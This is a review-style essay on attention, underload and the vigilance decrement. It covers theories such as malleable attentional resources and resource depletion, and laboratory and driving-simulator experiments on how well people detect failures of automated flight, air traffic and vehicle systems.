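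MART predicts the slower braking, but the comparison is weak. The manual data came from earlier studies, so the drivers may have faced a different hazard or had different expectations. A driver whose car normally slows down by itself may also reasonably wait a moment to see whether it will do so again, which adds to the reaction time even if the driver is paying full attention. Experienced drivers presumably brake better in ordinary cars too, so to support MART, an experiment would need to show that automation slows novices more than it slows experts.

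Reaction time may not be the best measure of whether someone can cope. Louw (2017) found that taking a long time to take over from an automated car did not in itself make drivers more likely to crash. They were more likely to crash if they started to avoid the hazard too late, given how quickly the car was closing in on it.

In an experiment by de Winter and Stanton, automation improved drivers' performance on a second task and reduced the effort they reported. The drivers responded quickly to conspicuous events (a stop sign, a pedestrian crossing the road and a car braking in front of them). But they often did not react when the automation failed less conspicuously, while their own car was moving slowly.

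These drivers' difficulty seems to have depended on how noticeable the event was. If automation had simply left them with too little attention, they would probably have had trouble with the pedestrian as well. A supporter of MART can answer that a pedestrian in the road demands little attention because the danger is obvious, whereas a failure that is hard to notice demands a lot. That may be true, but without a separate measure of how much attention each event requires, supporters can adjust this explanation to fit any pattern of hits and misses.

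### Beyond the car

MART is a theory about attention in general, so it should apply outside driving. Young and G. F. Clynick applied it to aviation in a 2005 flight study. Other researchers have run flight experiments that bear on the theory, although they designed them to study inattentional blindness, the failure to notice something in plain view because attention is elsewhere. In *Repeated Induction of Inattentional Blindness in a Simulated Aviation Environment*, sixty non-pilots completed the last five minutes of a simulated landing twice, with full automation, partial automation or none. Each time, something intruded on the runway. On the first landing, 42 of the 60 failed to notice the intrusion, although it directly affected whether landing was safe.

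NASA researchers also found that people monitoring flight automation were just as likely to miss a critical event as people flying by hand. Under the strong form of MART, the people flying by hand should have had more attentional capacity and so been less likely to miss it. However, flying is hard for beginners, so high workload may have caused the misses by people flying by hand, while low workload caused the monitors' misses.

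Another comparison is more favourable to MART. Among people following automated navigation instructions, those who reported less mental demand were more likely to miss a critical event. Everyone was following the same kind of instructions, so the difficulty of flying by hand cannot explain the difference. But it is unclear whether low demand reduced their attention or paying little attention made the task seem undemanding.

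In 2006, Young and Stanton cited two pieces of outside support for MART. They wrote that Bailey and Scerbo had lent it credence in a study of people supervising reliable automation, and that Straussberger and colleagues had invoked it to describe a possible consequence of monotonous air traffic control. Invoking MART to interpret monotony does not test it, because monotony could also cause low arousal, boredom or falling effort.

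Researchers have nevertheless written with growing confidence that underload harms performance. In 2002 Young and Stanton wrote that nobody had yet firmly established a link between the two. Nine years later, in *Task pre-loading*, Young and Birrell wrote that underload had long been accepted to be as harmful as overload, and cited Young and Stanton's 2002 work as an example. The experiments in between had mostly shown that the attention ratio falls and that drivers brake later in automated cars, which is less than the later wording suggests. Young and Stanton still discussed MART in *Driving automation* (2023), and in 2024 Young used it to explain why supervisors cope badly with failures.

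A more convincing test would control how long people can look. People could work under light or heavy load for several minutes, then switch without warning to the same demanding task, presented at a fixed pace. If capacity had shrunk, the lightly loaded group would start badly and catch up over the following minute. Measuring pupil size would help show whether low arousal was responsible, and paying half of each group for good performance would help show whether low effort was. The experiment should also include an easy manual task with no automation. No published experiment appears to combine these features.

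The manual task matters because Young doubted in 2021 whether underload exists outside automation, and he extended that doubt to MART. In the strong form of the theory, capacity should shrink whenever demand is very low, even in work done by hand. If problems arise only when a machine is in charge, people may have stopped preparing to act because they expect the machine to do it, or they may look away because it has been right so often. Neither explanation requires attentional capacity to shrink.

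MART also depends on the disputed assumption that watching a machine demands little. If watching is hard work, a supervisor who does it properly has a high workload even when nothing is happening, and MART does not predict that their capacity will shrink.

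## Theory: is watching too easy or too hard?

For a long time, most researchers assumed that watching demands little. *The Vigilance Decrement Reflects Limitations in Effortful Attention, Not Mindlessness* (Grier, Warm and colleagues, 2003) describes the traditional view that vigilance tasks are tedious but harmless, and that people detect fewer signals as a watch goes on because the lack of work lowers their arousal. In the 1990s, Joel Warm's group at the University of Cincinnati began asking people to rate how demanding these tasks were, and the ratings were very high. The group concluded that watching is hard work and that the decline in detection, called the vigilance decrement, is a form of exhaustion. If they are right, "underload" is the wrong word for what people experience when they monitor automation, and extra work should wear them out faster.

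### Watching as hard work

According to the resource-depletion account, deciding whether each event is a signal uses some of a limited supply of attentional resources, and a continuous watch leaves no time to replace them. Performance should therefore decline faster when the task uses more resources, and only rest or a lighter task should stop the decline.

Warm, Raja Parasuraman and Gerald Matthews argued for this account in 2008, using the workload ratings and measurements of blood flow in the brain. *Cerebral Hemodynamics and Vigilance Performance* (Warm, Matthews and Parasuraman, 2009) describes the blood flow measurements in detail. Active brain tissue produces more carbon dioxide, which widens the blood vessels and increases the flow. An ultrasound probe on the side of the head can therefore give a rough, continuous measure of how hard each half of the brain is working.

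In the first of these experiments, people watched pairs of lines for 30 minutes. One group had to spot pairs in which one line was slightly taller than the other. A second group had to spot pairs in which both lines were 3 mm taller than usual, so they had to remember the usual height. Detection and blood flow fell together in both groups, but blood flow was higher overall in the group that had to use memory. A third group looked at the same lines without a task, and their blood flow stayed level, so watching a dull display for half an hour was not enough to lower it.

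A later experiment tested whether people would keep up their performance if they did not have to watch all the time. Participants watched a simulated air traffic display for 40 minutes, looking for aircraft on collision courses. For some, a recorded voice said "look" to warn that a collision course was about to appear. When this warning was perfectly reliable, people could ease off between warnings, and their detection did not decline. It did decline when the warning was 80% or 40% reliable, and most of all when there was no warning. Blood flow in the brain followed the same order, but only in the right half and only when the aircraft were faint. Warm and colleagues suggest that the task has to be hard enough before such differences appear.

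Falling blood flow shows that the brain is doing less, but not why. The reading could be the same whether someone has run out of resources or stopped trying. Comparison with the group without a task can't distinguish these explanations, because that group had no task effort to withdraw. In a 12-minute version of the task, detection fell while blood flow and blood oxygen stayed level. Warm and colleagues suggest that these measures take longer to change. But much of the decline in detection happens early in a watch, so blood flow may reveal little about that period.

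The evidence on difficulty is mixed too. Hemmerich and colleagues cite several studies in which performance declined more on harder tasks, and the decline is also larger when signals are hard to see. Yet people did better when experimenters made the task harder by varying the targets more. Curley, Rhodes and colleagues (2026), in *Conflict and control in error monitoring during sustained visual discrimination*, had 30 adults do both versions of a line task like the one in the blood-flow experiment. They expected more false alarms when people had to remember a standard, but found more when people only had to compare the two lines. Accuracy fell from 91% in the first quarter to 89% afterwards, with no significant difference between the versions. They suggest, based on computer simulations, that keeping the standard in mind prepares people for the next pair. The experiment was small and focused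 on false alarms, but its result fits poorly with the idea that using memory drains a monitor's mental resources faster.

Nobody has established what the resource is. Some researchers have proposed glucose, but Hemmerich and colleagues point to reports that low blood sugar did not impair sustained attention. Helton and Russell (2015) argue that the decline comes from the loss of specific resources for controlling attention rather than a general loss of willpower. This makes the account easier to test, because a break should help most when it rests those resources.

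Rest helps, even in very short breaks. *The vigilance decrement* describes an early experiment in which 30-second interruptions every five minutes markedly reduced the decline. A break that short might be enough to restore a resource, but it also relieves the monotony, so the benefit does not show which explanation is correct.

### Attention that withdraws

Ian Robertson and colleagues proposed in 1997 that people miss signals because a repetitive task leads them to stop thinking about it. When signals are far apart, people control their attention less deliberately and respond out of habit. This explanation, called the mindlessness account, differs from the older idea of low arousal because someone can be wide awake and still act mindlessly. It predicts that people will perform worst when the task is most routine, and that they will report little mental effort.

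To encourage mindlessness, Robertson's group reversed the usual task. People pressed a key for every ordinary event and held back when the rare signal appeared. Steady pressing should become automatic, so that people press even when the signal appears. Those who reported many everyday lapses of attention did worse on this task, as the account predicts. However, Grier and colleagues point out that in an earlier experiment with an ordinary vigilance task, absent-minded people did as well as everyone else. They rated the task as more demanding, which suggests that they had to work harder to keep up.

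Grier and colleagues then compared the two kinds of task directly. Sixty-four students spent 50 minutes acting as quality inspectors in an electronics factory. Every three seconds, a picture of a part appeared for a fifth of a second, showing a large dot with a smaller dot on either side. One part in 20 was damaged, which meant that one of its small dots was 1.5 cm from the large dot instead of 1 cm. Half the students pressed a key for damaged parts and half pressed it for good ones. Afterwards, 16 students in each group rated their workload on the NASA-TLX. The rest completed a stress questionnaire before and after the watch. A separate group of 64 students sorted cards by suit for four minutes, to check that the questionnaires could register an easy task.

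Both groups of inspectors rated their workload almost identically, near the upper end of the scale, while the card sorters rated theirs near the lower end. The inspectors also became more preoccupied with how well they were doing, going from 0.20 standard deviations below the average for a large British sample to 0.56 above it. Grier and colleagues concluded that people who find a task so taxing, and worry so much about their performance, are not doing it mindlessly.

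Detection fell in both groups, but it fell less among the students who pressed for good parts, even though Robertson had designed that procedure to make people more mindless. The smaller drop seems to count strongly against his account, but it is hard to interpret because failing to press counts as a detection in the reversed task. A student who stops responding for a moment gets credit for any damaged part that goes by. These students also wrongly rejected 15.8% of good parts, compared with 3.0% in the other group.

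Some of the results also fit the idea that people withdraw their attention from the task. The inspectors' task engagement ended well below the average of the British sample, while the card sorters' did not. People can find a job exhausting and still disengage from it. The inspectors had worked for 50 minutes and the card sorters for four, so part of the difference in workload ratings may come from the length of the session. The students rated their workload only once, at the end, so we cannot tell from the ratings whether their effort rose or fell during the watch.

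### How an easy task can be hard work

Judging one part in Grier's experiment was easy, but the students, like Mackworth's observers, had to keep watching even when nothing was wrong. They judged 1,000 parts to find 50 damaged ones and could miss one by looking away for a second, so the task took nearly all of their attention. Someone supervising a slow chemical process usually needs to check the display only occasionally, so the high ratings from these experiments may not apply to that job.

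Keeping attention on something dull also takes effort. An easy lecture can still be tiring to follow to the end. A listener who starts daydreaming avoids that effort, and so does an operator who stops watching the automation properly. Two operators at the same quiet display may therefore have very different workloads, and the one with the lower workload may be neglecting the job.

Workload scores are also hard to interpret because the NASA-TLX questionnaire combines ratings of mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and how well people think they did, so a high score can partly reflect frustration. *Mental effort and discomfort* (2018) reports that during a demanding memory task, people's ratings of effort and discomfort were closely related, but effort ratings tended to fall over time while discomfort ratings rose. Someone who rates a 50-minute watch after it ends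 may partly be reporting how unpleasant it had become.

High ratings are therefore good evidence that these tasks are a burden, but weak evidence that people have run out of resources. "Underload" can still describe how little a quiet display requires a person to do, but it is misleading when applied to someone who is working hard to keep watching it.

### Constant capacity, spent on something else

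David Thomson, Derek Besner and Daniel Smilek tried to combine the two positions in 2015. In their resource-control account, as Hemmerich and colleagues describe it, people have the same amount of attentional capacity throughout a watch. The mind wanders by default, and people need control to keep their attention on a task. As this control weakens, more of their capacity goes to unrelated thoughts.

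Mind wandering could make performance fall more on harder tasks even if a person's total capacity stays constant. Suppose that capacity is 100 units, and that an easy task needs 40 and a hard one needs 80. At the start, mind wandering uses 10 units, leaving 90, which is enough for either task. Half an hour later it uses 40, leaving 60, which is still enough for the easy task but 20 too few for the hard one. A steeper decline on hard tasks, which Warm's group regarded as evidence of depletion, is therefore equally compatible with constant capacity. It is harder to explain in this way why people also do badly on very easy tasks, unless those tasks encourage much more mind wandering.

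Mind wandering increases as performance falls, which the account predicts, and this happens even in the roughly ten-minute task in *Examining the association between vigilance and mind wandering* (2025). It is less clear why control should weaken. Thomson and colleagues suggested that people adopt less effortful strategies as they learn how rare the signals are, which Hemmerich and colleagues consider rather abstract. There is little direct evidence for the account. One study found a small correlation between the decline in detection and the decline in control, while another found no decline in control.

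Robert Kurzban and colleagues had offered a possible reason in 2013. In their opportunity-cost model, people unconsciously compare the benefit of continuing a task with the benefit of doing something else, and they feel what they give up by continuing as mental effort. Daydreaming is always available and immediately rewarding. *Feeling the force* (2018) explains that a harder task makes people give up more because it leaves less room for daydreaming. If the reward for the task is fixed, continuing becomes less worthwhile over time, and people put in less effort.

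This model predicts that better rewards or a more interesting task should slow the decline without any rest, and that tempting alternatives should speed it up. The model is difficult to refute unless researchers measure the value of those alternatives separately, because they could otherwise explain any lapse by saying that the person had something better to think about. *When do we experience effort?* (2026) rejects the link between cost and the feeling of effort, but people could still be weighing costs and benefits even if that feeling has another source.

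### Watches that nobody chose

*In Search of Vigilance* (Hancock, 2013) argued that researchers and employers create the vigilance decrement by making people watch. Hancock compared it to an iatrogenic disease, one that medical treatment causes. In his view, observers detect less over time because they are adapting sensibly to poor conditions imposed by others, not because they have lost any capacity. He therefore held designers responsible and wanted them to stop creating jobs that consist of enforced monitoring.

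Hancock had earlier co-written a paper that called underload in vigilance a myth, and both arguments treat long watches as stressful. Unlike the depletion account, the later argument predicts that people who choose to watch, or who care about what they are looking for, should show little or no decline even if the watch is equally long and difficult.

Hemmerich and colleagues reply that detection also declines outside the laboratory, in automated driving, surveillance and military monitoring. This is good evidence that the decrement is not just a laboratory effect, but it does not refute Hancock's main argument, because employers and machines also make people keep watch. Other evidence in their review partly supports him. People do better when they can control the pace of a vigilance task, and in one study the sensitivity of people inspecting mammograms for cancer did not decline with time.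 But reading mammograms is also assigned work, so the high stakes may matter more than free choice. High stakes may not be enough for supervisors of automation, since a pilot also has good reason to care about a failure but almost never sees one.

### Slowing the decline without rest

The depletion account and the newer accounts differ most clearly in what they predict when people become more involved in a task but get no extra rest. If resources run down, trying harder may improve performance from the start, but it should not stop the decline and might even make it steeper. Greater involvement should let people sustain their performance if the decline comes from directing their capacity elsewhere.

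Robison, Flores and Rudd (2026), in *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement*, tested this by telling some people how well they were doing. Students looked for a zero among similar characters that appeared for 40 milliseconds each, about one per second. After each block of 90 characters, everyone had a ten-second pause. One group saw their accuracy for that block during the pause and the other saw only a countdown, so rest could not explain any difference between the groups.

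The first experiment lasted nine minutes and had 595 participants. Without feedback, sensitivity fell by 0.60, measured as the average fall divided by the standard deviation of people's individual changes. With feedback it hardly changed. Part of the benefit came from an improvement after the first block, when students first saw their scores. From the second block onwards, sensitivity fell by 0.50 without feedback and 0.27 with it. In an 18-minute version with 99 participants, it fell by 1.09 without feedback and 0.40 with it. In their figures, feedback usually only reduced the decline, although Robison and colleagues describe it as having eliminated the decline.

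A third experiment with 281 students at a more selective university found no effect of feedback. Robison and colleagues then compared the samples and found that feedback had helped most among students with lower scores on reasoning tests. They suggest that students with higher scores were already good at noticing when their performance slipped. This explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the results, and the third experiment also took place in a different laboratory.

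The first two experiments are hard to reconcile with simple depletion, since ten seconds of feedback restored more than ten seconds of rest. Motivation is not clearly the explanation either, because in the third experiment students' motivation fell as the task went on, whether or not they received feedback. Feedback may instead help people notice that their attention has drifted. This would fit older experiments in which even false feedback helped if people thought it was real, because it too gave them a reason to check what they were doing.

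Evidence on rewards and interest mostly supports the newer accounts. *Advances in vigilance research* (Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek, 2026) introduces recent studies that link greater motivation and interest to less mind wandering and a smaller decline in performance. Some of this evidence is correlational, so people may lose interest because they are doing badly. Hemmerich and colleagues also report that rewards during a watch improved performance only briefly, whereas under the opportunity-cost model the benefit should last as long as the reward is worth having.

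Supporters of depletion have also had to defend the idea that observers become less able to distinguish signals from ordinary events. Fraulini (2017) does so in *A critical examination of research theoretical underpinnings*, responding to Thomson's 2016 criticism. However, McCarley and colleagues (2026, cited by Lupiáñez and colleagues) again found changes in bias, lapses and guessing, and no change in sensitivity. But lapses are not decisive evidence against depletion, because an exhausted observer could have them too.

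The evidence counts against the strict forms of both original positions. People can slow the decline without extra rest, which they should not be able to do if it simply reflects depleted mental resources. They also often find watching hard work, which they should not if they do it mindlessly. Lupiáñez and colleagues conclude that no single account explains all the findings.

The two original positions may also describe different tasks. Hemmerich and colleagues cite an experiment in which performance declined markedly under both low and high cognitive load but held steady at a level between them. This pattern fits an inverted U, and the experiment tested three levels of load instead of two. Later work has not always reproduced the result, and participants looked for frequent small changes on a screen, not for the rare failures of a reliable system.

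## Laboratory experiments on monitoring alone and monitoring while busy

Experiments on supervising automation come closer to a monitor's job. People watch a system that handles most problems by itself, and the experimenter makes it miss a few. If people miss failures because they have too little to do, those who only watch should do badly, and some extra work should help them. Extra work should instead make them do worse if they miss failures because their attention is limited. Most of the experiments since 1989 have found that it does make them do worse, although one of them also produced some of the best laboratory evidence for underload.

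### A dull watch with an imperfect aid

When the FAA was planning computer aids that would turn air traffic controllers into monitors, its researchers Thackray and Touchstone (1989) tested whether people would still notice problems that the computer missed. In *A Comparison of Detection Efficiency on an Air Traffic Control Monitoring Task*, forty students each watched a simulated radar screen for two hours. Sixteen aircraft moved along two flight paths, and a problem appeared about every 200 seconds. Sometimes three Xs replaced an aircraft's altitude, which was easy to spot. At other times two aircraft on the same path had the same altitude, which students could find only by comparing the numbers. A problem disappeared after 90 seconds if the student didn't respond.

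Half the students had an aid that announced matching altitudes. It missed two of the 24 pairs, one in the first half hour and one near the end. The experimenters had warned these students that the aid would miss a few pairs and told them that finding those was an important part of the job.

Students with the aid found 35 of the 40 pairs it missed (two for each of 20 students), and students without it found 36 of the same 40. The first time, students with the aid took longer, averaging 28 seconds against 14 for those without it, largely because some of them took very long. By the end of the session, the averages were 26 seconds with the aid and 24 without, not a significant difference. Thackray and Touchstone had expected the reverse, because they thought students would rely on the aid increasingly as time passed.

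On a nine-point scale, the students' boredom rose from about 3 to 6 and their tiredness from about 5 to 7, equally in both groups. Two hours of monitoring also made detection worse in both groups. Every student found the early pair, but in the last half hour they missed nine of 40. The aid appeared to add little to this decline, but with only 20 students in each group, it could have lowered detection at the end by 20 or 25 percentage points without producing a significant difference.

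It is also doubtful that the aid left anyone underloaded. Students who had it still had to scan the screen for Xs, and they found them as quickly as students without it. Thackray and Touchstone suggested that the aided students had stayed attentive because they saw themselves as the computer's backup. The researchers cautioned that future systems would fail far less often, and that only long field studies or highly realistic simulations might settle the matter.

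### When other tasks compete

Four years later, *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reported much larger losses among people who had other work to do. Automation complacency means checking an automated system less often than its reliability warrants, and so missing its failures. Pilots and accident investigators had worried about it for years, but nobody had measured how it affected performance.

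The participants used a personal computer that simulated three of a pilot's tasks at once, each in its own window. In the tracking task, they used a joystick to keep a drifting target in the centre. In the fuel task, they switched pumps on and off to keep two tanks at the right level, and sometimes a pump stopped working. In the monitoring task, they watched four gauges showing temperature and pressure. The pointers normally wavered around the middle of the scale, but a malfunction made one of them waver around a different point.

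Automation monitored the gauges. When it detected a fault, a red light came on and the computer corrected the fault within four seconds. When it missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the person had ten seconds from the start of the fault to notice the pointer and press the right key. After that, the fault corrected itself.

An earlier technical report, *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), gives the details for 24 adults who did all three tasks. Each ten-minute block contained 16 malfunctions. The automation always handled 14 of them for some people and always nine for others. For the rest, it alternated between 14 and nine from one block to the next. Everyone completed four half-hour sessions.

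People caught 33% of the automation's failures when its reliability was constant and 82% when it varied. The gap was clear after about 20 minutes. In a second experiment, people only had to monitor the gauges, and they caught nearly all the failures whether or not reliability varied. The two experiments had 40 participants in total, so the second presumably had about 16.

Automation that handles 14 of 16 malfunctions is 87.5% reliable by itself, and a supervisor who catches a third of the malfunctions it misses raises the total to only about 92%.

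Being busy did not by itself cause the missed failures, although these results are often cited as evidence that busy people miss them. During practice, the same people did all three tasks by hand and detected most malfunctions. Those with variable automation also had all three tasks, and they caught 82% of the failures without doing any worse at tracking or fuel management. They evidently had enough attention to watch the gauges as well. The people with constant automation seem to have stopped giving the gauges that attention once the automation was monitoring them.

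The number of failures cannot explain the gap either, because both groups faced an average of four and a half per block. Parasuraman and colleagues suggested that when a device behaves the same way each time, people quickly form an opinion of it and stop questioning that opinion.

People were no better at detecting malfunctions when the automation missed seven in every ten minutes, nearly half of the total, than when it missed two. This result is hard to explain as misplaced trust in a good machine, because people should not rely on a system that misses so many faults. The participants may not have known how unreliable it was, because a failure they overlooked left the green light on and then corrected itself. They could learn to check more often only from the failures they caught. When the experimenters switched the automation off for the last 20 minutes, the people who were used to constant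 reliability improved, but they still detected fewer malfunctions than the others.

The instructions may also have contributed. The experimenters told participants to focus on tracking and fuel because the gauges would be automated, but also to supervise the automation and correct anything it missed. Participants who neglected the gauges were therefore partly following instructions.

The single-task result counts against the simplest version of the underload argument, in which people miss failures because they have nothing to do but watch. But the task was not very quiet, since a pointer was always moving and, if failures were as frequent as in the three-task version, between two and seven occurred every ten minutes.

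### One failure in half an hour

Molloy and Parasuraman (1996), in *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure*, made failures much rarer, with one in each 30-minute session. They divided 36 people into three groups. One group did the tracking, fuel and engine-monitoring tasks together, another only monitored the engine gauges, and the third did only a simple visual vigilance task.

| What people did | Detected in manual practice | Detected the single failure | Last ten minutes compared with first ten |
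|---|---|---|---|
| Simple display only | 83% | 42% | Worse |
| Engine gauges only | 100% | 88% (fall not significant) | No difference |
| Engine gauges, tracking and fuel | 83% | 58% | Worse |

The busy group's result agrees with the 1993 experiment and extends it to a system that fails only once in half an hour. The people with the simple display had the least to do, but surprisingly they missed more than half of the failures. They also did worse late in the session than early on, as one would expect if their attention gradually faded during the dull task.

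However, the people who monitored only the engine gauges had no other work either, and they did well throughout. The lack of a second task therefore can't fully explain the poor performance on the simple display. Four moving pointers may hold attention better than a plainer display. The change on the simple display may also have been harder to see, since people missed some of these changes even during practice, when those watching the gauges missed none.

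Only the two engine-monitoring groups watched the same gauges with different amounts of other work. The group with more to do had a lower detection rate (58% compared with 88%), which is evidence about overload, not underload. The lightest task had a rate of 42%, which makes the three rates look like an inverted U, but it also used a different display, so the rise from 42% to 88% may have little to do with load.

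The percentages also rest on very few observations. If the groups were equal, each had 12 people. Twelve people with one failure each cannot produce a rate of 88%, but 21 out of 24 can, so each person probably faced two failures in separate sessions. If so, the simple-display group caught 10 of 24 failures and the busy group caught 14. Even if all 24 observations in each group were independent, the true rate could plausibly be from about 25% to 61% for the simple display and from 39% to 76% for the busy group. These ranges overlap too much to conclude that people detected fewer failures with the simple display than when busy. The comparisons between early and late failures have about 12 observations on each side, so one person could shift a percentage by eight points.

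A larger experiment suggests that poor detection of a very rare failure is not just a chance result from small samples. In *Near-Perfect Automation*, Sibley, Devlin and colleagues (2021) had 73 people supervise an automated system for 40 minutes as it searched three feeds. The system made only two errors, a miss and a false alarm. Just 34% of the participants noticed the miss, while 67% noticed the false alarm. The difference makes sense because a false alarm draws attention to something, whereas a miss looks like normal operation.

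It is less clear whether these people were underloaded. They had three feeds to watch and could look at only one at a time. Those who caught the errors spent longer looking at the central feed and returned to it more often, so some misses may have depended on where people happened to be looking. The experiment also had no group that searched the feeds by hand, so we cannot tell how many people would have missed the same target without the automation.

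Sibley and colleagues also found that people trusted the system less after catching an error and more after missing one. This is reasonable from the participants' point of view, since to someone who misses the only failure, the system appears to work perfectly. Poor monitoring can therefore sustain itself, because operators who miss failures lack the evidence that would have led them to watch more carefully, at least until someone else discovers the consequences.

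### More reliable machines, harder displays

In two studies reported in *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems* (Bailey and Scerbo, 2007), people flew a simulated aircraft by hand while monitoring several automated displays for failures. They monitored less well when the displays demanded more thought, the opposite of what we would expect if underload were the main problem. They also did worse when the automation was more reliable, and as they gained experience with it. The same research tested whether people would catch a single failure in the course of three sessions.

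These people were flying the whole time, so they probably had enough work to avoid underload in every condition. The studies therefore don't show whether a harder display would help someone who was only watching. The effect of experience is more informative. If people missed failures because the simulation was unfamiliar, they should have improved with practice. *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity* (Bailey, 2004), a dissertation that appears to describe the same two studies, reports that people who trusted the automation more were also worse at monitoring it. Trust may have led them to check less, but the experiment with near-perfect automation suggests that worse monitoring can also increase trust.

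The evidence on reliability is inconsistent. Parasuraman and colleagues had found no difference between automation that handled 56% of malfunctions and automation that handled 87.5%. In *Detecting Automation Failures in a Simulated Supervisory Control Environment*, Foroughi, Sibley and colleagues (2019) gave 96 people three automated displays at once, with reliabilities of 70%, 85% and 95%, and detection was much the same on all three. Eye tracking showed that people divided their gaze about equally among the displays, as if they were judging the whole system instead of each part. Reliability may matter mostly when it is close to perfect, or when people have enough time with one machine to learn how seldom it fails.

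Foroughi and colleagues also varied workload directly, and their participants detected fewer failures when it was high than when it was low. Their experiment had 96 participants, each of whom worked under both conditions, so it is stronger evidence that being busy causes misses than the comparison between groups of 12. But even the lighter condition involved three displays that failed quite often. The result doesn't rule out that detection also declines when workload is much lower, and an experiment with only two levels of workload could not have shown a decline at both extremes.

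*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review, concluded that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention. Parasuraman co-wrote the review and several of the main experiments, so it is not an independent assessment. Its conclusion is a fair description of the 1993 results, but it does not cover every missed failure, since the people with the simple display in 1996 had no manual task competing for their attention. They may have been looking at the screen while thinking about something else, in which case those thoughts took attention from the display much as a manual task would.

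### A middle speed

The experiments on supervision mostly compare two amounts of work. In *An examination of sustained attention during complex multitasking scenarios*, Rann and Almor (2025) presented letters at three speeds, although their participants had no automation to supervise. Students pressed a foot pedal for every letter that appeared on a screen except X, while using a steering wheel to keep a cursor on a moving target. The gap between letters was one, two or four seconds, and the session lasted about 12 minutes.

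In the first experiment, which had usable data from 56 students, sensitivity to the difference between X and the other letters rose and then fell during the session when the gap was one or four seconds, but stayed steady when the gap was two seconds. Rann and Almor suggested that the middle speed balanced too much demand and too little. However, average sensitivity over the session was about the same at all three speeds, so it did not follow an inverted U.

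The second experiment left out the middle speed to compare the other two with more data, so it could not check this finding. Sensitivity rose and then levelled off at both speeds. With four-second gaps, students responded more slowly as the session went on, which Rann and Almor attributed to underload. With one-second gaps, students kept responding as quickly, but their hits rose and then fell, and their steering was less accurate throughout. Rann and Almor attributed the drop in hits and the poorer steering to overload.

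Those explanations are plausible, but they depend heavily on assuming that slow letters produce underload and fast ones produce overload. A student with four seconds before the next letter may also see no reason to hurry. Even at the slowest speed, about 80% of the letters required a response, so the students were never waiting for a rare event. The experiment supports the claim that different parts of performance suffer at different speeds better than it supports the claim that monitoring when little happens makes people miss failures.

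### From the laboratory to the control room

Automation failed far more often in these experiments than it does in service. The most reliable automation in the 1992 report failed 12 times an hour. Even the single-failure experiment had one failure every 30 minutes, and the air traffic aid failed twice in two hours. Since people detect rare signals less well than frequent ones, the laboratory figures probably overstate how well people detect failures in service, at least where no separate alarm helps them.

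Experimenters use so many failures because rare ones take too long to collect. If a system failed once a month, 12 people would each have to watch it for two months to produce 24 observations, which would still be too few to measure a moderate difference between two ways of organising the job. An experimenter can use only one or two failures per person and recruit more people, as Sibley and colleagues did, but each person still spends only 40 minutes with the machine.

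The participants also knew they were in an experiment, and often knew that the automation would fail. Many were students with a few minutes of training and no responsibility for real aircraft. Skilled operators know better what to look for and have stronger reasons to care. But skill does not seem to prevent complacency. The 2010 review found it in experts as well as novices and concluded that simple practice does not eliminate it.

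Short sessions in particular could hide underload. A student can treat two hours of watching as unusual and mildly important, as Thackray and Touchstone suspected theirs did. An operator who has worked a hundred uneventful night shifts has had time to form the habit of not looking, and may also be short of sleep. The good results from people who only monitored the engine gauges are therefore weak evidence of how well people would monitor over months. The harm from extra tasks is easier to generalize to real work, because it appeared within half an hour and operators still have other duties after months on the job.

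## Driving studies: supervising a car that drives itself

Driving studies can compare supervising a machine with doing the same job by hand. Most adults can already drive, so they need little training, and experimenters can send them down the same road with the automation on or off. In a partially automated car, the automation controls speed and steering while the driver watches the road, ready to take over if it fails. Many experiments also give drivers a film to watch or a phone to use, which makes it hard to separate underload from distraction. Experiments in which drivers only supervise are therefore more informative about underload.

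### How much work the automation removes

The best estimate of how automation affects drivers' workload comes from *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving on workload*, a review by de Winter, Happee and colleagues (2014). It pooled 32 studies, nearly all in simulators, in which drivers rated their workload on a scale from 0 to 100%. The average was 43.5% for manual driving, 38.6% with adaptive cruise control and 22.7% when the car controlled both speed and steering. Adaptive cruise control makes little difference because drivers who steer still have to look at the road and correct their course at least every three seconds.

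In all 15 comparisons, workload was lower when the car controlled both speed and steering than when the person drove manually. Average workload fell from 61% to 15% in the six comparisons from Young and Stanton's experiments, but only from 38% to 28% in the other nine. Most of these studies used the NASA-TLX, which includes physical effort, so part of the drop reflects drivers having less to do with their hands and feet.

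Lower workload does not necessarily make people worse at watching. In one of the nine, drivers in a real military convoy looked for target silhouettes beside the road. Automation lowered their workload from 51% to 40%, and they found targets faster (5.75 seconds instead of 7.45) and distinguished them better (a d′ of 2.10 instead of 1.85). These drivers had specific targets to look for, and their workload was still moderate.

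### Active and passive fatigue

Desmond and Hancock argued in *Active and passive fatigue states* (2001) that automation would change the kind of fatigue drivers experience. Active fatigue comes from making continual adjustments for a long time, as on a busy motorway, and passive fatigue comes from rarely or never having to act. If they are right, automation will relieve drivers who are tired from too much work but may worsen the fatigue of those who have too little.

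Saxby, Matthews and colleagues (2013), in *Active and Passive Fatigue in Simulated Driving*, produced both kinds of fatigue in a simulator. In their first experiment, 108 students drove for 10, 30 or 50 minutes. A third of them had to steer against gusts of wind, a third drove normally, and a third supervised a car that controlled its own speed and steering. The supervisors had to watch two red diamonds on the display and press a control if either turned into an arrow to signal that the automation had failed, but this never happened.

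Engagement fell in all three groups, by about 1.6 among the supervisors, 0.7 among the normal drivers and 0.4 among those driving in the wind, measured in standard deviations of people's individual changes. The supervisors also gave the lowest workload ratings, averaging 34 out of 100 compared with 43 for normal driving. Supervisors and normal drivers gave similar ratings after ten minutes, but the normal drivers' ratings then rose while the supervisors' stayed level. Saxby and colleagues suggest that supervisors lost interest mainly because the task offered no challenge.

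In the second experiment, 168 students spent 10 or 30 minutes in one of the same three conditions. Everyone then drove by hand on a straight road without wind. Two and a half minutes later, a parked van pulled out in front of them. Those who had supervised the car took an average of 1.38 seconds to brake, compared with 1.22 seconds for those who had driven normally and 1.16 seconds for those who had driven in the wind. At 100 km/h, a car travels more than four metres in the 0.16 seconds between the first two averages. Most drivers hit the van, including all 28 who had supervised for 30 minutes.

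The experiment measured an after-effect of supervising, not failure detection, because the automation was already off when the van appeared. The delay also lasted longer than the minute or so that Young thinks attention needs to recover, so reduced attentional capacity probably does not explain it unless recovery is slower than he estimated.

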